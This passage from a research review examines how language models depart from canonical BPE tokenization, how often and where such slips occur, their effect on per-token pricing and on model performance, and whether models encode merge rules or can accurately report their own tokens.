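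Conditioning on canonical output in this way keeps the probabilities of the canonical sequences in the same proportions to one another. Dividing by Z makes those probabilities add up to one again.

The change always improves the model's fit to real text. The usual measure of fit is the log-loss, −log₂ p(v), which is the number of bits needed to encode the token sequence v with the model's probabilities. Real text is canonical once the tokenizer has encoded it, so its loss under g is

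−log₂ g(v) = −log₂ p(v) + log₂ Z.

Since Z is less than one, log₂ Z is negative, and the loss on every text falls by exactly −log₂ Z bits, whatever the text's length or subject. If half of a model's samples are canonical, for example, the loss falls by one bit per text.

Vieira and colleagues estimated Z for six models from 2,000 samples each and calculated the losses on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences. The last column below works back from the rounded losses to Z, so it is approximate:

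| Model | Ordinary loss (bits per string) | Loss with canonical output only | Gain | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 199.1 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 193.1 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 188.2 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 169.7 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 165.0 | 164.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 160.1 | 1.4 | 0.38 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain of 1.4 bits gives Z = 2^(−1.4), or about 0.38. So about 62% of the texts it writes without a prompt contain at least one non-canonical pair of tokens.

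That sounds like poor knowledge of the tokenizer, but a single slip anywhere makes the whole sample non-canonical. If a model slips with the same probability ε at every token, a text of n tokens is canonical with probability

Z = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 256 tokens, a Z of 0.38 corresponds to an ε of about 0.4%, or one departure from canonical segmentation in roughly 265 tokens. Dong and Qin also found that re-encoding changed a much larger share of answers than of tokens during reinforcement learning.

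*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proves that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens are added after it. For BPE this follows from the pair theorem, because the forbidden pair is still there. Pre-tokenization allows a few exceptions, such as two single-line-break tokens in GPT-2, which become canonical when a word follows them.

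Sample length therefore matters a lot when comparing models. The Llama models' estimates of Z stopped falling once samples could be 256 tokens long. GPT-2's estimates were still falling at 1,024 tokens, where Vieira and colleagues cut its samples off, so its true values of Z are probably much lower than those in the table.

### Where the slips occur

In 2024, Geh and colleagues found that the canonical share of unprompted samples falls as the samples get longer. They tested Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M, a small model with a different architecture, on samples of up to 128 tokens. The formula above predicts such a decline even if the slip rate stays constant. Most of the non-canonical samples were not English prose, and many were code or text in other scripts.

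For ordinary English, the canonical segmentation usually has nearly all of the probability. Llama 2 assigns 99.6% to the canonical segmentation of "Tokens" and divides the remaining 0.4% among the other 51 segmentations. Geh and colleagues also searched for a likelier segmentation of an English sentence, adding words gradually and allowing up to an hour for each search, but never found one. They prove that finding the most likely segmentation is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and the search can't be exhaustive for long texts.

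For rarer words, the most probable segmentation can differ from the canonical one. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless", with the space before it, into ␣tong|uel|ess. Gemma gives this segmentation a probability of 0.474 and ␣tongue|less a probability of 0.518. The difference is larger for the string "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical segmentation Hyp|nop|atu|rist has a probability of only 0.0004 and Hyp|no|patu|rist has 0.9948.

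Vieira and colleagues listed the forbidden pairs that their six models produce most often. Many are common words split in a non-canonical place, such as normal|ized, polite|ly and eat|en from GPT-2, and beg|ins, membr|anes and diff|usion from Llama. They could not find a pattern that explains why the models split these words incorrectly and not others.

The listed pairs account for only a small share of the slips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most frequent pair is two of the wide spaces common in Chinese and Japanese text, and it occurs about once in 100 samples. The twenty most frequent pairs together occur about 0.018 times per sample. But if 62% of samples contain a slip, there must be at least 0.62 slips per sample on average. If both estimates are right, the listed pairs account for at most 3% of the slips. The rest must come from several thousand other pairs, each occurring less than once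 in 10,000 samples. Most slips therefore seem to be unlikely draws from a very long list of possible mistakes.

Some of the listed pairs may not be mistakes. Several consist of two tabs or two special spaces, which may be exceptions like GPT-2's two line breaks. The pair test would count an exception as a mistake if Vieira and colleagues had not found it.

Unusual formatting can lead a model to give other segmentations of a passage more probability than the canonical one. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the entry on the actor Robert Boulter has its title between equals signs, several line breaks in a row and a hyphen written as "@-@". Among the segmentations of this passage that Vieira and colleagues listed, the canonical one ranks fourth for GPT-2, with 2.7% of the probability. The others differ mostly in how they group the line breaks, spaces and symbols, though one of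 the less likely ones also splits an ordinary word, star|ring.

### Languages, tasks and prices

Chatbots also depart from canonical segmentation at times. When this adds tokens, users can pay more for the same answer, because companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Chatzi and colleagues gave seven models short Wikipedia texts to translate, correct or rephrase. They ran each prompt 100 times and looked for answers with identical text but different numbers of tokens.

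In one example, Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German twice, in the same words. One version took 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model split the words for "southeastern" and "Brazil" differently, which made the second version 7.7% more expensive. Such price differences reached about 15%. They also occurred in commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili led to identical answers at different prices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no price differences, although it wrote a few non-canonical answers.

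For the two open models in the study, the researchers could check every token. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained at least one slip, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second:

| Language of the answer | Translation | Spelling correction | Rephrasing | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
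| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 | – |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |

Both models produce non-canonical segmentations far more often in Turkish and Swahili than in English. Those languages probably make up a small part of the training data, and their words take more tokens, so each answer has more chances for a non-canonical split. The mathematics column is hard to compare with the others because worked solutions are longer.

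The difference between rephrasing and spelling correction is more informative, because both tasks start from short Wikipedia texts. For the correction task, Chatzi and colleagues replaced about one in ten lowercase letters with a random one. Llama's slip rate in English was 0.2% when rephrasing and 5.5% when correcting. A likely reason is that some misspelled words survive in the answer, and the model has seen few examples of how the tokenizer splits them. A model that could work out the canonical segmentation from the letters would slip much less often on misspelled words.

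### How slips spread

A model conditions on its own output as it writes, so one non-canonical segmentation can affect later ones. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate longer texts into German and tracked the words that were segmented non-canonically at their first occurrence. In 88% of these cases, the model used the same non-canonical segmentation for every later occurrence of the word. In 10% it switched to the canonical segmentation for all later occurrences, and in the remaining 2% it used both.

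The model may be copying its earlier tokens, which would mean that a single example in the text can outweigh what it learned about the word in training. Another possible explanation is that the words in this sample, which are not a random selection, are ones the model already tends to split this way. A model that gives ␣tongue|less a high probability will tend to write it each time, whether or not it copies. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how often the model produces the same non-canonical segmentation the first time it writes the word in a fresh translation.

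Non-canonical tokens also seem to make later ones more likely. In preliminary experiments, the MARS fellows found that each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2 on average. According to *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, the effect fades with distance. For OLMo-7B, the factor fell from 2.6 one or two words later to 1.35 thirty to sixty words later. The fellows also re-segmented a growing share of a prompt's words without changing its text. When half the words were re-segmented, the models wrote non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as after an ordinary prompt.

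The fellows caution that random changes to the context can have similar effects. An unfamiliar prompt makes a model less certain about what comes next, so it spreads probability over more tokens, including forbidden ones. The slip rate could therefore rise even if the model doesn't detect the segmentation. A useful comparison would be a prompt with typos that is segmented canonically and makes the model equally uncertain.

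These results and Zheng and colleagues' finding that models nearly always write canonical tokens, however the prompt is segmented, can both be true because the slip rate starts so low. Suppose a model normally slips on 0.2% of words. Seventeen times that is 3.4%, which still leaves more than 96% of words canonical. The change would look much larger if whole answers were counted instead of words. A 100-word answer would be entirely canonical 82% of the time at the lower rate and only 3% of the time at the higher one.

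The task may also matter. An instruction-tuned model that answers a re-cut question starts a new text after the turn marker, while a model that continues a re-cut passage may be more likely to keep the passage's segmentation. Measuring the slip rate in both situations, with the same model and prompts, would show how much of the difference comes from the turn marker.

### Ruling out forbidden tokens

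If slips reflected deeper confusion, preventing them might improve models. The exact method is to discard every text that contains a slip and start again, which for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 2.6 attempts per text. A method that takes less computation is to set the probability of tokens that would cause a slip to zero at each step and scale up the rest. Vieira and colleagues prove that this local method, like the exact one, can't worsen the model's fit to canonical text.

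The two methods give different results because a model can start a word with a token that the word's canonical segmentation doesn't start with. If it has begun the word "Thing" with Th, the local method forces it to write some other word, just as a prompt that ends in Th would. If it starts again instead, it may begin with T.

The local method's gain also shows how much probability a model assigns to forbidden tokens on real text. On newspaper sentences, the gain was less than 0.1 bits per sentence for the two larger Llama models. On WikiText it was about 2.5 bits, or 1% of the loss. WikiText's strings are only about two and a half times as long as the newspaper sentences, so its odd spacing and symbols probably explain much of the difference.

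Vieira and colleagues then built the restriction into GPT-2 small and medium and fine-tuned them on text from the same two collections. They reasoned that a model that no longer has to learn which tokens are forbidden could use the freed capacity for something else. For comparison, they fine-tuned the ordinary versions on the same text. The table gives the losses in bits per string for the setting that stayed least close to the original model:

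| Model and text | Ordinary, before | Restricted, before | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Restricted, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, newspaper | 201.4 | 200.7 | 143.7 | 143.6 |
| Medium, newspaper | 195.0 | 194.5 | 128.6 | 128.3 |
| Small, WikiText | 369.2 | 367.0 | 331.7 | 331.7 |
| Medium, WikiText | 334.1 | 333.2 | 293.9 | 293.7 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved both versions, and the restriction added at most 0.3 bits of further improvement. On WikiText, the small model's advantage from the restriction fell from 2.2 bits to nothing. The ordinary model had evidently learned to avoid the forbidden tokens in this kind of text from seeing enough of it. The result is little evidence that writing canonically takes up much of a model's capacity, although a model trained with the restriction from the start might behave differently.

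Chatzi and colleagues tested whether the local method improves a model's writing. They found places where Llama and Qwen had departed from canonical segmentation and generated new continuations from there, with and without the restriction. The restricted versions were usually as good or very slightly worse. In German, Llama's translation score went from 0.72 to 0.70, and its accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 37%. The largest drop was in Llama's Portuguese spelling correction, from 0.81 to 0.72. Dead ends like the one after Th may explain these small losses. A model that departs from canonical segmentation generally seems to be writing the right text in the wrong tokens, so correcting the tokens does little to improve the text.

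Chatzi and colleagues also point out that, in theory, restricting a model to canonical segmentations may not bring its distribution over texts any closer to real text than the original model's. The guaranteed gain of −log Z applies to token sequences, not to the text readers see. A model's full probability of writing "Thing" includes both T|hing and Th|ing, and ruling out the second removes some of that probability.

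### Larger models and joined words

In a comment on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, Brendan Long reported that 0 to 5% of the tokens models wrote were non-canonical, depending on context, and that the rate seemed to fall as models got larger. The fellows replied that they had not seen this trend in their experiments, which included a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Long suggested that they were measuring different things, since the fellows counted whole texts and Long counted tokens. The trend was strong within model families and weaker between them when measured by token.

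Vieira and colleagues' estimates don't settle whether larger models keep more closely to canonical segmentation. GPT-2 large has a higher canonicality rate than its two smaller relatives, but Llama 3.1 8B has a lower one than Llama 3.2 3B. These rates also apply to whole texts, so they depend on how long the texts are and how much code or foreign text each model writes. A fair test would count non-canonical segmentations per token when models of different sizes reproduce the same texts.

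Long also got several models to write non-canonical tokens by asking for the word "key" immediately followed by "board". They wrote key|board, although the tokenizer has a single token for "keyboard". The same discussion has results for Llama-3.2-1B on ten such words, including "lighthouse" and "overflow". The model produced the right word in 41 cases, and in 38 of them it used a non-canonical segmentation.

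These are common words, so the model must have seen their canonical tokens many times. Its tendency to avoid forbidden pairs is strong in ordinary writing, but a simple instruction can overcome it. The model writes "key" as it would if asked for that word alone, and then the instruction makes "board" the obvious continuation. To use the canonical segmentation, it would have to plan the joined word before writing the first token.

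### A noisy rule or no rule

The fellows ask whether models' flexibility about segmentation might be a sign of underfitting, meaning that the models have not fully learned the pattern in their training data. A model could have learned something equivalent to the merge rules but still produce non-canonical segmentations because it applies them imperfectly. Alternatively, it may have no general rule and have learned only which tokens tend to follow which, word by word and pair by pair.

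A low canonicality rate is compatible with both a general rule and remembered examples, because the softmax would give non-canonical tokens some probability even if the model had learned the rule perfectly. Where the non-canonical segmentations occur is better evidence. A model with a general rule should do nearly as well on unfamiliar words as on familiar ones, whereas a model that relies on remembered examples should do worse where examples are scarce and fall back on pieces that look sensible or occur often.

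The evidence mostly fits the second description. Slips are more common in Turkish, in Swahili and among misspelled words, and fine-tuning on a particular kind of text makes them rarer in that kind of text. Gemma's preference for ␣tongue|less is what we would expect from a model that divides words by meaning when it has only weakly learned the correct tokens. It still gives almost half of the probability to ␣tong|uel|ess, a split it would not choose without having learned something about the tokenizer. But "tongueless" is a dictionary word that was probably in Gemma's training data. For "Hypnopaturist", which can hardly have appeared there often, the canonical segmentation gets almost no probability.

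A noisy rule could explain a higher slip rate for rare words, because rare tokens have poorly trained embeddings and a model might apply its rule less reliably to them. But it doesn't explain "Hypnopaturist" well. Noise should make a model unsure between several segmentations, and here a wrong one is about 2,500 times as likely as the right one. Geh and colleagues chose this example because it is extreme, though, and one string can't show what models do with invented words in general.

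The probability that models give to non-canonical segmentations may partly reflect meaning. Geh and colleagues had three models answer multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and mixed in the probabilities of the answers' non-canonical segmentations. Accuracy rose in eight of nine cases. Llama 2 improved from 30.8% to 34.0% on one science test, but most gains were about one point or less, which is within the range of chance for 1,000 questions. If the effect is real, it is evidence that models can read and write non-canonically segmented text, but it has no bearing on whether they know the merge order.

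A third possibility, between these two readings, is that a model has learned the effects of the earliest rules, which join very common letter pairs and shape almost every word, but not those of the thousands of later ones. Some general learning is plausible, since Sato and Sasano's small models picked up traces of merge order from neighbouring letters. Researchers could test this possibility by having a model copy invented words and sorting the results by how early the deciding rule comes in the merge list. If the model chose the canonical segmentation reliably when that rule was early but no better than chance when it was late, it would have learned the early part of the list as general rules and the rest, at most, as individual cases.

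## What the evidence shows about a model's knowledge of itself

The MARS fellows' case against full knowledge of the merge rules rests on how models read unusual segmentations. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* gives the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A model that had the merge rules in its circuits could restore the canonical form of any segmentation.
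2. Its performance would then not depend on how far a prompt was from that form.
3. Performance does depend on that distance.
4. So models have not encoded the rules, or have encoded them only lossily.

Counted in splits and joins, the distances for "Thing" in GPT-2 are:

| Segmentation | Tokens | Distance from T\|hing |
|---|---|---|
| T\|hing | 2 | 0 |
| T\|h\|ing | 3 | 1 |
| Th\|ing | 2 | 2 |
| T\|h\|i\|n\|g | 5 | 3 |

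Th|ing is further away than T|h|ing, although it has fewer tokens, because it takes a split and a join to reach it.

### Having the rules and restoring the canonical form

Merge rules only join pieces. A model that had only the rules could restore T|hing from T|h|i|n|g, which is where the tokenizer itself starts, but not from Th|ing, because no rule splits Th. For that, it would also need the spelling of Th. So a model might have every rule and still fail because it can't retrieve spellings. For such a model, distance also ranks the two cases in the wrong order, since T|h|i|n|g, at distance 3, is easier than Th|ing, at distance 2.

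Training also does little to teach a model to restore canonical segmentation. The canonicalization function φ returns every sequence in canonical text unchanged, so leaving the input as it is is always correct. The merge rules help predict the next token, and a model could have learned them for that purpose without being able to apply them to tokens it has already received. The fellows distinguish "reader invariance", how a model responds to different segmentations, from "writer invariance", whether it gives them much probability in its own output. The argument from distance uses only evidence about how models read.

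### The costs of restoring

Even a model that could restore every token might do worse on text split into smaller pieces, because restoring words leaves fewer layers for answering the question. Building "hing" from single letters takes three merges, each depending on the one before, so a network that did one round of merges per layer would need three layers. A network could take shortcuts, but Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 does need more layers for words split into more pieces.

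T|h|i|n|g also takes up five positions, while T|hing takes up two, and the model can't delete the extra three. It computes the hidden state at the h before reading the letters that follow, and later words can still attend to that state. The whole prompt is longer too. Finally, the model may recover the word but still treat it as misspelled, as Zheng and colleagues propose.

Most of these difficulties grow with the number of pieces, so a model that encoded all the merge rules could still perform worse when text is split more finely.

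### Length and distance

The decline is well documented, but mostly as a function of how finely the text is split, not of distance. The curves the fellows cite from Zheng and colleagues plot scores against the length of the prompt in tokens. That study's main tests only add cuts, so each extra token normally adds one to the distance, and the two effects can't be separated. Ghosh and Jyothi came closest to separating them with a comparison that kept the length almost canonical. Accuracy still fell on average, so length doesn't fully explain the decline.

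Differences between languages are another problem for the idea that models restore the canonical form. A tokenizer has one merge list for all languages, so a model that applied it should restore Hungarian text as accurately as English text. Ghosh and Jyothi found much larger losses in some languages than in others. However, a model might restore tokens equally well in every language but handle leftover pieces less well in languages it has seen less often.

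### What survives of the argument

Better evidence comes from cases in which length and distance are equal. Llama 2 continues the text normally after ad|vanced but not after advance|d. Both have two tokens and are one split away from the single token "advanced", so they should require about the same number of extra layers and positions. A model with a general way of restoring tokens should continue normally after both.

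The arithmetic results support the same conclusion, because grouping the digits from the right improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy without changing the number of tokens. However, Llama's digit groups come from its pre-tokenization pattern, not its merge list, so the result is evidence about restoring in general, not about the merge rules in particular.

The evidence still supports the claim that these models don't reliably restore the canonical form of what they read. They might nonetheless have the merge rules and use them only when writing. The claim that they encode the rules "lossily" is hard to test until someone specifies what is lost, because almost any result between chance and perfection would fit it. A more specific claim, such as that models have learned the first thousand rules but not the rest, could be shown to be false.

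All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. The fellows write that they don't know whether frontier models show the same sensitivity, and users of closed models can't test this because they can't choose how their prompts are split into tokens.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the decline predicts something different:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
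|---|---|---|
| Longer distances between words confuse the model | Keep the canonical tokens but number their positions as if each had been split | Accuracy falls although there is nothing to restore |
| Restoring a word takes too many layers | Copy the hidden state of the whole token into the position of the last fragment at an early layer | Accuracy recovers |
| Leftover pieces distract the model | Stop later words from attending to any fragment except the last | Accuracy recovers |
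| The model can't retrieve spellings | Compare added cuts (T\|h\|ing) with moved cuts (Th\|ing), using equally common tokens | Moved cuts do more harm |
| The rules are available only in writing | Have the model both read and copy the same invented words | It writes them canonically but doesn't restore them when reading |

More than one explanation could be right, so researchers would need to run these experiments on the same model and the same texts.

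The fellows also suggest testing whether single characters are easier for a model to read than a random segmentation far from the canonical one, which would make the curve of performance against distance U-shaped. A model that applied the merge rules should show something like this, because the rules start from single bytes. In the averages published so far, single characters are harder than random segmentations, but the random segmentations were also coarser. A fair comparison would use segmentations at the same distance from the canonical one.

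The most direct test of merge order would train two small models on the same text with the same vocabulary, but reverse the order of two merge rules, such as (a,b) and (b,c). Researchers could give both models new strings split into single-letter tokens and look for signs that one model groups "abc" as ab|c and the other as a|bc. Knowledge of words could not explain the difference, because both models would have read the same words. Researchers would still have to rule out a preference for whichever token each model had seen more often.

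### Why tokenization is a good test of self-knowledge

The fellows present their question as part of a larger one about what models know about their own properties and training. Tokenization is a convenient property to start with because anyone who has an open model's tokenizer can compute the exact right answer for any string, including new ones. Answers to questions about a model's goals can't be checked this way. The tokenizer also shaped every example in the model's training, so a failure can't be due to a lack of exposure.

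Researchers can also change the tokens without changing the text. A prompt can contain "Thing" as T|hing or as Th|ing, and someone who sees only the text can't tell which. If the model's answer changes with the tokens, the answer must depend on something other than the text.

The true tokenization is harder to check for closed models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes measurements of two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, made in September 2026 through Anthropic's token-counting service. The service returns token counts, which Anthropic describes as estimates, but not token boundaries. The researchers appended a number to a short phrase one digit at a time and saw the count rise at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on. This suggests that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, though the researchers note that they can't rule out a segmentation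 that changes as the string grows. An outsider could therefore roughly check a Claude model's statement about how many tokens a sentence has, but could check a statement about boundaries only by inference.

Testers who ask a model about its own output also need to keep the original tokens. In a comment on the fellows' agenda, Brendan Long describes a toy model that writes a three-digit answer to an addition problem one digit at a time. Re-encoding the text turns the three digits into a single token, so the model appears to have done the sum in one step. If the model were asked how many tokens it had used for the answer and correctly said three, a tester who counted tokens in the re-encoded text would mark it wrong.

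### Behaviour, representation and report

A model can reflect a fact about its tokenizer in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its behaviour can be consistent with the fact, as when it avoids writing the token "ing" after the token "Th". It can represent the fact internally, meaning that part of its hidden state carries the information and other parts of the network use it. Or it can state the fact correctly when asked.

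None of these guarantees the others. A model could avoid Th|ing through thousands of separate habits, without representing canonicality. It could also correctly state that "Thing" has two tokens because a web page gave the number. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an introspective report to be grounded, meaning it would change if the internal state it describes changed. The paper's example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. To test grounding for tokens, one could segment "Thing" as T|h|ing and see whether the model's answer changes from two to three.

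Even if a model bases its token count on the tokens it receives, this is not necessarily introspection in a strong sense. The tokens are the model's input, so counting them is more like perception. By contrast, the input does not contain the answer when a model is asked how the tokenizer would split a word it received as single letters, or which tokens the model itself would write.

### Asking models about their tokens

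There is little direct evidence on whether models can report their tokens. The forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* describes asking models how many tokens a sentence has, or telling them to write a sentence with a given number of tokens. It reports that the answers were plausible but right only by chance. The post gives no scores and doesn't name the models.

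The writer argues that models probably "know" how many tokens are in their input, because the count is so conspicuous, but that training has taught them to answer as the training text does instead of checking. A commenter doubts this and asks what part of training would reward exact counting. Learning to stay within a token budget might reward estimates to the nearest few hundred. The commenter compares this to the blind spot in human vision, which people don't notice although it affects everything they see.

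The commenter's doubt seems reasonable. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so the number of tokens can in principle be computed from the positions of the first and last tokens. But predicting text rarely requires this count, so the model may have no circuit that converts positions into a number it can output. The commenter suggests looking for internal features that represent token counts, which could reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's output.

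The closest thing to a systematic test is a study by Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models from 2025 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 2 to 12 disks. The models were DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking and o4 Mini. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required, and calculated

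T = estimated tokens / actual tokens.

A perfect estimate gives T = 1. The models overestimated by about 24% on average when they had written that the task was too long for their limits, and underestimated by 19% when they had not.

These averages are weak evidence about whether models can count tokens. High and low estimates cancel out, so an average near 1 could hide large individual errors. The study also has no baseline. A model could estimate the length without any information about its tokens, either from the number of words it had written or from the number of disks, since the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Igbinedion and colleagues describe the estimates as perceived effort and note that models have no access to the tokenizer's internals.

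*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked models to predict how many tokens they would use on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predicted too few, and their predictions were worse without a worked example in the prompt. But these predictions depend on estimating how much work a task will take, which a person could get wrong even if they knew exactly what a token is.

Some tests that seem relevant use "token" to mean something other than a unit of the model's tokenizer. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people averaged 89.24% on a set of tasks that included "token awareness", while the best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 65.60%. The tasks involve words and characters, and people can't see a model's tokens.

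An older study has the same limitation. Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, told seven models to write paragraphs of a specific length between 50 and 149 words, then asked them in a separate conversation how many words each paragraph had. GPT-4 gave the requested number for 3 of 100 paragraphs, one other model did so for 1, and the rest for none. The study took the requested number as the right answer, so a model that wrote 60 words instead of 56 and then counted them correctly would have been marked wrong.

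There seems to be no published test of whether the leading models of late 2026 can state the number or the boundaries of their tokens. A good test would compare a model's answers with simple estimates based on text length, and with the answers of a model that has a different tokenizer. It would include invented words and the same text in several segmentations. The model's tools would also have to be switched off, because a model that can run programs could download a public tokenizer and get every answer right. The fellows know of no study on whether access to the merge list would make a model's reading more stable.

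### Wrong tokens and mistaken beliefs

It is risky to infer what a model "believes" about its tokens from what it writes if the model hasn't reported that belief. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) told open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. In a noticeable share of over 11,000 trials, a model wrote the same word again in different tokens. The researchers call these cases phantom edits and conclude that the model believed it had replaced the word, because the token numbers had changed.

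A simpler explanation fits most of the cases analysed in detail. For Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one token with one other token, mainly the same word with a leading space added or removed. The brackets may have caused this difference. In "[February]" the word follows a bracket, so the tokenizer uses the token without a space. If the model leaves out the brackets and copies the word after an ordinary space, the canonical token is the one with the space. The model would then have failed to replace the word but written it correctly.

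Another 19.7% of the phantom edits used more tokens than the input, for example un|bel|ievable for "unbelievable", and the brackets explain these less easily. Ayoobi and colleagues did not ask the models whether they had changed the word, but they did block the tokens that had produced phantom edits. Phantom edits then fell to at most about 5% of the results, and successful replacements became more common. This is weak evidence of a mistaken belief, because a model that can't write the old word can do little except write a new one.

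### When behaviour and report come apart

Research on introspection has better tests of the gap between what a model does and what it reports. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they measured the model's own preference directly as

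Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other.

Both methods usually picked the right sentence, but they agreed only weakly. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25. The models could answer questions about grammar, but their answers did not closely match the knowledge of grammar that evidently affected their predictions.

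Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted other models' probabilities. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. In these pairs, a model's answers predicted the other model's probabilities about as well as its own. So the answers reflected what similar models have in common, and the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to itself. A second experiment, on which word comes next, gave the same result.

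The method would suit tokenization well because researchers could compare the probabilities a model gives to T|hing and Th|ing with its answer when asked which split its tokenizer uses. The most useful comparison would be with a similar model trained on the same text but with a different merge order. If both models gave the same answers, they would be repeating general facts about tokenizers, but if each described its own splits, the answers would depend on something particular to each model.

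Other evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the fifth word, without writing the answers out. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The researchers chose to ask about words rather than tokens, so the result doesn't show whether models can predict their own segmentation. They also didn't control for how similar the models were, a problem that Song and colleagues address with near-twins.

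In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then got better at saying what its first word would be, although the training had included no questions of that kind. Training on a behaviour can therefore improve a model's reports about it. Whether training on large amounts of canonically tokenized text similarly improves reports about tokens is an open question. It seems less likely, because the model would have to turn a pattern in its output into a number or a list of boundaries.

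A correct report can also depend on an internal state without describing it accurately. In earlier experiments, researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's hidden states, and the model sometimes reported that something had been added. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even though the researchers had explained the difference to them. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying it as a change to their hidden states.

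Unusual segmentations raise the same difficulty. A model that calls Th|ing strange may only be reacting to unfamiliar input, as it would to a typo. A test of self-knowledge should therefore require the model to distinguish unusual segmentations from real misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues' misspelling test did.

### How far the lesson extends

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, also has an exact value. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that a text's style and topic influenced models' reports of the temperature, and that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. As with tokens, a model can give a sensible answer by reasoning about language models in general.

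Models can report some facts about themselves, even though they fail on tokens and temperature. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained models to give different features random amounts of weight in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately. Like tokens and temperature, the weights were an exact property, and the controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred them from the question. But the models may have been recalling something stored during training rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

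The difference may arise because a weight in a decision changes which answer the model gives, in terms the model already uses to describe choices. A token boundary mostly changes how the model receives and writes the same words, and few ordinary questions depend on it. Reports about preferences or confidence may therefore be more accurate than reports about tokens, but they are harder to check. Developers train models to answer many questions about themselves, so a fluent answer may come from that training. Evidence from small open models is also a poor guide to the best models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested models with up to 15 billion parameters, warns that its results don't estimate what frontier systems can report.
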